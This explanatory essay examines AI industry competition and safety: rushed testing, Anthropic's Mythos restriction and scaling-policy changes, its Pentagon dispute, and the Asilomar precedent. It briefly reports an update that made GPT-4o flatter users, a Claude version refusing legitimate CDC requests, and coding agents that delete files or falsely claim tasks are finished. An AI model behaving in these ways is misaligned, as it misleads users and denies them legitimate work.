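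A member of the testing team defended the schedule to the Post in more detail, saying one week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed them beforehand, lined up human evaluators in several cities, and agreed with the leadership that OpenAI would launch an earlier version it had already tested if the results were alarming. This plan let the company keep its date without releasing a model that failed, but it depended on one week of tests catching the problem and on a safety advisory group with little time to study the results. He said the team's verdict afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

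OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, so rivalry probably influenced the date. The article blames OpenAI's leaders and their commercial interests, which could have led to a rushed launch even without a competitor.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to evaluate its newest models, down from six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, also wrote that it had relatively little time with o3, which OpenAI released that month.

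The fall in testing time from six months to a few days overstates the decline in care. GPT-4 was a large advance whose abilities nobody had studied, while many later releases were modest updates to models that testers already knew. Software can also now run in hours tests that people once did by hand, and the week for GPT-4o covered only one set of tests. But competition may be partly responsible for these changes too, since a company that releases a new model every few months to keep up with rivals has a strong reason to automate its tests and treat each model as a small update.

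How much care OpenAI gave up depends on what longer tests would have found. One clue comes from a GPT-4 tester, who told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automation speeds up tests that people have already thought of, so it might not have found those capabilities any sooner.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and ChatGPT began to flatter people. It praised absurd business ideas and applauded a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

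In an unusually frank account published that May, OpenAI explained that it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The standard test results looked fine, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results, and it decided to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

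This is weak evidence about racing, because OpenAI didn't say that fear of a rival played a part. It does show a problem with relying on customers to keep models safe, because the trial users liked the fault. They were judging single answers, in which flattery is pleasant. Once millions of people saw it at the same time and shared the worst examples, the company reversed its decision within days.

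### What customers can punish

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has made models safer. Alignment means getting a model to do what its makers and users intend. He says the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better tools for checking them. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A separate model then scores the results. Misalignment scores fell substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even as their models became more capable.

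This is good evidence that competing companies can improve on safety, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was "a different story altogether", though it sold to the same customers. If customers forced companies to build well-behaved models, xAI should have improved too or lost its place in the market. Rinehart also quotes Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI days after the GPT-4o launch and now leads alignment work at Anthropic. Leike says that his team had a score to improve for the first time because of auditing tools. This suggests that much of the improvement came from a new way of measuring misbehaviour, which safety researchers built.

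Still, companies have a commercial incentive to fix some faults. A company whose coding agent deletes a customer's files or falsely reports that it finished a task will lose that customer.

The incentive is much weaker when the customer isn't the one who gets hurt, which is the hazard externality again. If a model helps somebody make a pathogen, that user has no complaint, and the victims never chose the product. Rare disasters are also hard for buyers to punish, because a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe looks just like a safe one to almost everybody who uses it, until it's too late for their choices to help.

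Rinehart writes that nothing guarantees the trend will hold for much more capable models, and he names Anthropic's Mythos as a case where safety work may struggle to keep up.

### The model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including its AI competitors Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

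The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed that the model was unusually capable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test couldn't show how the model would do against a well-protected target.

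Holding the model back seems to have cost Anthropic little. It promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the company's annual revenue rate at more than $65 billion by August. At that rate, $104 million is about 14 hours of sales. The larger cost was the sales Anthropic gave up by not offering the model to everyone, but there is no public figure for it. After the free credits, partners would pay five times the price of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model that spring. If the price reflects what the model cost to run, Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to the public anyway.

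The announcement was also very good advertising, though the danger was real. The technology newsletter Stratechery, in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, expressed sympathy for cynics who see such warnings as scaremongering for marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, mostly because it was very good at turning known flaws into working attacks.

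OpenAI came close to matching Mythos within weeks. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in April with guardrails against hacking, and in May it offered vetted defenders a version with fewer guardrails. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who considered that version roughly equal to Mythos. Epoch AI thinks such comparisons relied partly on an early version of Mythos Preview. The version Anthropic gave its partners completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By July a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done better on that test than Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

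OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, needed about three months to pass it, and in the meantime restricted its own models, though less strictly than Anthropic did. OpenAI had started its scheme for vetted users before Anthropic's announcement, so it wasn't simply copying. Both companies also knew that the White House was considering executive actions on the release of such models, which gave them a reason to look responsible.

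### How the restriction ended

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. One week later it gave everyone access to Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

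Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares on the stock market. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company had become more confident in its guardrails. Fable 5 passes risky questions about hacking or biology to the weaker Opus 4.8, and early data showed that at least 95 per cent of sessions did not need this. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to release such models widely, and it may have been finishing the safeguards when it wrote the June statement. But it was also about to seek investors while OpenAI was already selling a strong competing model, so it had strong reasons to judge the safeguards good enough.

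Mythos 5, the less restricted version, remained available only to vetted users. Anthropic had reached much the same arrangement as OpenAI, with a guarded model for the public and a less guarded one for approved defenders. Dafoe's account of competition predicts this convergence, and Anthropic, the stricter company, moved further. Nobody has shown that Fable 5's guardrails were too weak, so the convergence does not establish that the result was careless.

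Neither company could control developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later completed the same simulated network attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it was much less reliable, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

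Anthropic restricted its model to give defenders time before attackers gained these skills. It predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes from progress in open-weight models that the restriction no longer matters much, which would be right if Anthropic had meant to keep these skills from attackers for good.

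By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations publicly recorded 2.4 times as many serious flaws in April as the 2025 level, and 3.6 times as many in May. Some of the increase probably came from the sudden spending on searches, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already used other AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more minor flaw.

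## One careful company's pledge and its refusal

On 24 February 2026, six weeks before it held back Mythos, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training AI models if it could not make them safe enough. It argued that the world might become less safe if it stopped while less careful companies carried on. Two days later it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, although the Department had told it that other companies set no such conditions.

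### Two companies founded to make AI safer

The argument that if one developer holds back, a worse one will take its place is older than OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, were afraid that Google would build very powerful AI first. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

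In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter meant to prevent a race in the last stages of building AGI. If a safety-minded project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI's pledge is a promise to have an enmity of 0 towards a careful rival. A leader whose followers don't mind losing to it can take every precaution, because nobody has a reason to overtake it. But the leader has to believe the promise, and OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough, shares its values and is close to success. The charter didn't stop OpenAI from competing hard with Anthropic in 2026.

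The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Staying there took far more computing power than donations could buy. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay its investors a capped return, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Investors have little reason to welcome a company's promise to give up a lead they paid for.

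Several senior OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the idea was to lower the risk from the whole industry, partly by publishing safety methods that others could adopt and partly by setting an example that recruits and customers would reward. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

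OpenAI grew out of fear of Google, and Anthropic grew out of disagreements inside OpenAI, so two attempts to make AI safer each added a competitor. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when the same resources are divided among more companies, a larger share goes into speed. A real example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI rushed to launch because it feared Anthropic. In its defense, Anthropic can point to the safety policies that competitors adopted after it published its own. Nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic, so its record can't show whether founding it was a good bet.

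### A promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, including measures against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank, planning to fill them in as models improved.

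Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described this as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

The pledge was never quite unconditional. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. Under a footnote added in October 2024, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic admitted how high the overall risk was and pressed the US government to regulate.

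The policy changed what Anthropic built. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first two and a half years and credited it with spurring the development of better filters against chemical and biological weapons. The company put the ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. It also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and that California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require companies to publish such frameworks.

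But Anthropic also wrote the rules it had to meet, and it changed them several times. Anthropic admits in its version history that it once finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3, it removed defence against sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, for example that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with a weapon would more likely get it by bypassing the safeguards on a public one. Other revisions added thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research.

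### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors do. It separates the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs from those it expects to achieve alone, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide list unilaterally. It still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For AI that could automate AI research, it says it can't guarantee safety by itself.

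Anthropic replaced the old commitment mainly with disclosure. It publishes goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as binding. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Version 3.0 defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

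Anthropic can still defend going ahead by arguing that competitors' models would pose much of the danger anyway. If it makes this argument when the risk from the industry is high, it must publish what it knows about those competitors, explain how the comparison with them affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve.

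An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour obliges Anthropic to delay. It covers the situations in the first three rows below, but not the one in the last row.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one** | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
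| **It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain catastrophic risk** | To delay until it at least matches their safety |
| **A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| **A close competitor is careless, or the evidence is unclear** | No delay |

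When Anthropic is ahead, its promise resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes as much extra care as its lead allows and no more. When competitors are close, a single careless one releases Anthropic from any duty to delay. To use invented numbers, if four close competitors each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four are is only 41 per cent.

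The burden of proof has also moved. Under the policy from October 2024, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards when it was unsure. Under the appendix, Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, and the company concedes that it often won't have enough.

Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation for the change. It also said that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help anyone make a weapon, and slower laboratory studies finished after stronger models had already come out. A company with no competitors would have had this problem too. Washington had also become more interested in winning the AI contest than in regulating AI. And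 some of the safeguards that Anthropic expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a study by the think tank RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could still pause when the appendix didn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. Now the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. This looks like a higher bar, though Anthropic says it tracks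 the real danger better.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, changed the threshold for automated AI research. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible main cause. The threshold isn't met if progress stays constant only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company also now must show the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of nearly all of them.

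Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had crossed it. The appendix therefore matters much more, because its strictest promises apply to models that meet the same definition. But OpenAI had needed only about three months to pass Mythos on AISI's simulated attack. With a competitor that close, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else would soon reach the threshold, so its promise to delay while it was ahead probably didn't apply.

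Non-binding goals can still produce work. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding more ways around its own weapons filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, nearly three months early. That is an improvement, but Anthropic had chosen goals it thought it could achieve, while the old pledge was meant for cases where safety could not be achieved in time.

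### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their policies depend on competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if it could rigorously confirm that another developer had released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

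OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's appendix in one respect. OpenAI can relax only if it has evidence that a competitor is careless, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that its competitors are careful or far behind. Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest because it doesn't specify what evidence would count or what the company would do.

If every company reserves the right to lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one, a single careless company can lower the standard for all of them. A clause written to cope with a race to the bottom could therefore contribute to one. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its competitor doesn't prevent that. If a competitor's safeguards score 40 out of 100, OpenAI could go from 80 to 41 and still meet the condition, though it would also have to show that overall risk hadn't risen much.

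Matching a rival can also encourage caution. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, copying a careful rival could sustain Safe play at the highest level of risk, but the players could see each other's moves. AI companies would need similar information about one another's safeguards, and much of it is secret.

### Would a lone pause help?

Anthropic argues for version 3.0 on the grounds that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would "set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its influence on policy and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

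Critics reply that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. Anthropic made its promise in September 2023, months after Microsoft and Google had rushed out their chatbots, so it already knew that competitors might not stop. Critics argue that if competition justifies withdrawing the pledge now, it also justified never making it. Meanwhile, Anthropic benefited from the trust of employees, customers and officials who believed it would stop. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any one moment raising the alarm.

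The critics are right that the pledge was a weak commitment. In Choi and colleagues' model, a promise can end some races if breaking it carries a heavy penalty, but Anthropic's managers and board could rewrite this one with no penalty except damage to their reputation. Still, the pledge had some force, since it made Anthropic build the ASL-3 safeguards before the law required them. It bound the company only as long as the burden was one the company would accept, and Anthropic openly changed it before having to either pause or break its word.

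Whether a lone pause would help depends partly on how the dangers from different companies combine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is about 27 per cent. If one of them pauses for good and the others don't react, the total falls to 19 per cent. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the risk from each of the other two above about 14.6 per cent, perhaps because they take over its customers and researchers or because nobody shares safety methods with them any more. Models of lone restraint differ for the same reason. In Gan's model, lone restraint achieves about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it achieves nothing if a tied rival doesn't respond.

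Anthropic would also need to know how fast its customers and staff would leave, whether they would come back, and how governments would react. A company might lose some sales during a three-month pause, while a two-year pause could put it out of the race. When it wrote the original policy, Anthropic hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. A leading developer that published evidence that its next model was too dangerous to train might be far more likely to persuade them if it also stopped work.

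None of these facts was available in February 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that no developer had yet paused while others went ahead, so its argument was a forecast. The closest test since then came when Anthropic restricted Mythos. OpenAI also limited its own comparable models, which suggests that competitors don't always release what a rival holds back, but both companies were limiting release, not training.

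Amodei has since acted as though some restraint by a single company is worthwhile. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that he announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models on 30 November.

### The refusal

The dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over the wording of a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the basic facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed some uses that it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance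 of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

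Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said the Department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Those threats are hard to reconcile, since it makes little sense to call Claude a danger to national security while claiming to need it for national security.

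Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but it also required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

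That week, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause because less careful companies would carry on without it, but refused the Department's terms even though other companies would accept them. It had less to lose by refusing, which may explain part of the difference. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year to a company whose annual revenue rate passed $65 billion by August, while a long pause could have lost it its place at the frontier. Like Rotblat, who left Los Alamos without expecting to stop the bomb, Anthropic also had a reason for refusing that didn't depend on changing the outcome. It told the government that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

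### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a risk, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| Government measure | Ruling |
|---|---|
| **Designation under a law on defence procurement** | Struck down on 27 August |
| **Trump's order to all federal agencies** | Blocked on 27 August |
| **Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic** | Blocked on 27 August |
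| **Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act** | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Department could choose any supplier it liked, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on AI. The government had accused the company of having secret access to Claude on military systems, then backed away from that claim. Lin also noted that the Department kept negotiating after the penalties, telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

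The federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Department's reasoning. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the Department can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. The facts in Lin's order weaken this concern, because the limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see how the Department used Claude. The concern still has some basis, because in 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

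On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government. Until the court rehears the case, the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

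### What the government obtained

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Department's classified network on the night of 27 February, within hours of Trump's order. Under the terms OpenAI published, the Department may use its models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, and any use of Americans' private information must comply with existing law. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safety filters, run the models only in the cloud and involve staff with security clearances.

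Critics pointed out that these terms mostly repeated limits that the Department already had to follow or could change itself. In early March the two sides added a term saying the Department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Altman admitted he had rushed the original announcement.

Anthropic's refusal delayed the government by a few hours on paper, because another leading supplier accepted "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. Replacing Claude in practice took longer. The Department's demand for up to six more months of service suggests it couldn't switch at once, and the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos while the two sides fought in court.

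The refusal may also have improved OpenAI's contract. The March addition on purchased data addresses part of Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is out of date, and OpenAI might not have sought it if Anthropic had not just publicly lost a contract over the same issue. But OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting some limits, and nobody has shown what it would have accepted if Anthropic had signed first. The addition also leaves open what counts as intentional surveillance. On weapons, Anthropic had wanted a ban that would hold whatever the law allowed, and OpenAI's terms don't include one.

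It is even harder to tell whether the refusal changed anything the military did. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If that was true, the dispute was about who should decide, and the refusal prevented nothing the Department was planning. If it was false, OpenAI's terms would leave the Department more room than Anthropic's, and outsiders would probably never learn how it used the models.

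The episode also changed what other companies can expect if they refuse. In the stag hunt, a company with a careful rival gains only 1 point more by being careful than by cutting corners. If the government fines careful companies more than that, cutting corners becomes the better choice even for companies that trust each other. Hegseth's measures threatened such a penalty, since Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, which suggests that refusing can also help a company recruit. If both rulings stand, the next company to refuse such terms risks losing its military business, but the government can't order other agencies and private contractors to drop it as punishment for its views.

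## Common rules: genetic engineering in the 1970s and AI safety laws now

OpenAI could accept terms that Anthropic had refused because no law required the two companies to set the same limits. If Congress had banned mass surveillance with AI, neither could have won military business by being more willing to help with it. A common rule is a limit or standard that binds every competitor. It removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because a company that spends three months on safety tests doesn't fall behind if its rivals have to spend three months too.

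### What a fine has to outweigh

Suppose a company gains 10 by cutting corners, and the fine for doing so is 30. If the regulator detects 40 per cent of violations, the expected fine is 0.4 × 30 = 12, which is more than the gain, so the company complies. If the regulator detects only 25 per cent, the expected fine is 7.5, and the company profits by cutting corners. To deter the company with a fine of 30, the regulator has to detect more than a third of violations. If it can detect only a quarter, it has to raise the fine above 40.

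Competition can weaken such a rule without anybody changing it. A month's head start is worth more when a rival is close behind, so in a tighter race the gain from a violation might rise from 10 to 15. The expected fine of 12 would then no longer deter anyone, and the regulator would have to detect more than half of violations to deter them.

Fines are also limited in effect, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company that expects to be either dominant or bankrupt in two years has little reason to fear a fine imposed in three years, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect it. Regulators of drugs and aircraft avoid much of this problem by requiring approval before a product goes on sale.

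In a stag hunt, a much weaker rule can be enough, because it only has to make each company confident that the others will be careful. Biologists in the 1970s were probably in a similar position.

### A moratorium among rivals

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a method simple enough for many laboratories to use, so Berg's restraint could do little to prevent similar experiments elsewhere.

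In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signers promised to defer these experiments too, and historians know of nobody who broke the moratorium during the seven months before scientists met to decide what should follow it.

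About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, came to that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few would remain off limits. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that anyone whose experiment infected a person could face ruinous lawsuits. According to several accounts, that warning helped win the vote for strict rules the next morning.

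The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology research, turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow them or could lose their grants. Other federal agencies adopted the same guidelines for the research they funded. The guidelines did not bind companies, and Congress considered several bills to change that but passed none. Most companies followed them anyway, because they wanted to avoid a law and lawsuits, and because some towns, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, had made the guidelines compulsory for everyone.

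### Why competing scientists complied

These scientists competed hard for discoveries and prizes, and soon for money. But an accident would probably have infected the people in the laboratory first, so they bore more of the risk themselves than AI developers do for most AI dangers. The pause was also short and covered only some experiments. Cheating brought little benefit, because scientists get credit for a result by publishing it, which would have revealed the forbidden experiment. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from going ahead, were also among those asking others to wait.

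The race to make insulin in bacteria tested the guidelines harder. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with one at Harvard to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) before NIH had certified it. The researchers said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid before publishing. The breach came out within months, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the researchers about it. The next year the Harvard team took its work on human insulin to a military laboratory in England, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for it. Contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech, a company Boyer co-founded, had meanwhile won the race using synthetic DNA, to which the strictest requirements did not apply.

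The guidelines therefore changed how well-funded rivals worked, even when a major prize was at stake. But they didn't affect all the rivals equally, since the winner was a private company whose method needed less containment.

NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and by the early 1980s had exempted most experiments. Years of work had caused no known outbreak, and tests suggested that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very hard to turn into a dangerous germ. In one experiment, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus failed to infect mice. But American scientists had complained that the rules were letting European laboratories get ahead, and companies wanted to start production. The historian Susan Wright later argued that such pressures had shaped the changes, and that the experts had considered too narrow a set of hazards. Both explanations are plausible, but they are hard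 to separate because the evidence and the commercial pressure came at the same time.

AI is a harder case in nearly every respect. One government agency paid for much of the biology, whereas private investors fund AI and want their companies to move quickly. AI companies can also profit from work they never publish. The biologists had a simple technical fix, weakened bacteria, and nobody has an equivalent for a very capable AI model. Governments also want AI for military use, and even in biology the guidelines never applied to the Soviet weapons programme, which secretly used the same methods.

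The biologists also discovered that the danger was much smaller than they had feared, so the rules became lighter every few years, which made them easier to accept. The case can't show whether the rules would have held if the evidence had pointed to serious danger just as the industry was becoming valuable.

### Three laws on frontier AI

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover the most capable AI models. California's is SB 53, New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's is the AI Act. The EU column below covers only the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks.

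| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum level of care** | None. Companies write, publish and follow their own safety plans | None. Duties are mostly the same as in California | Yes, but vague. Companies must assess and reduce the most serious risks |
| **Who has the main safety duties** | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Any company offering one of the most powerful models in the EU |
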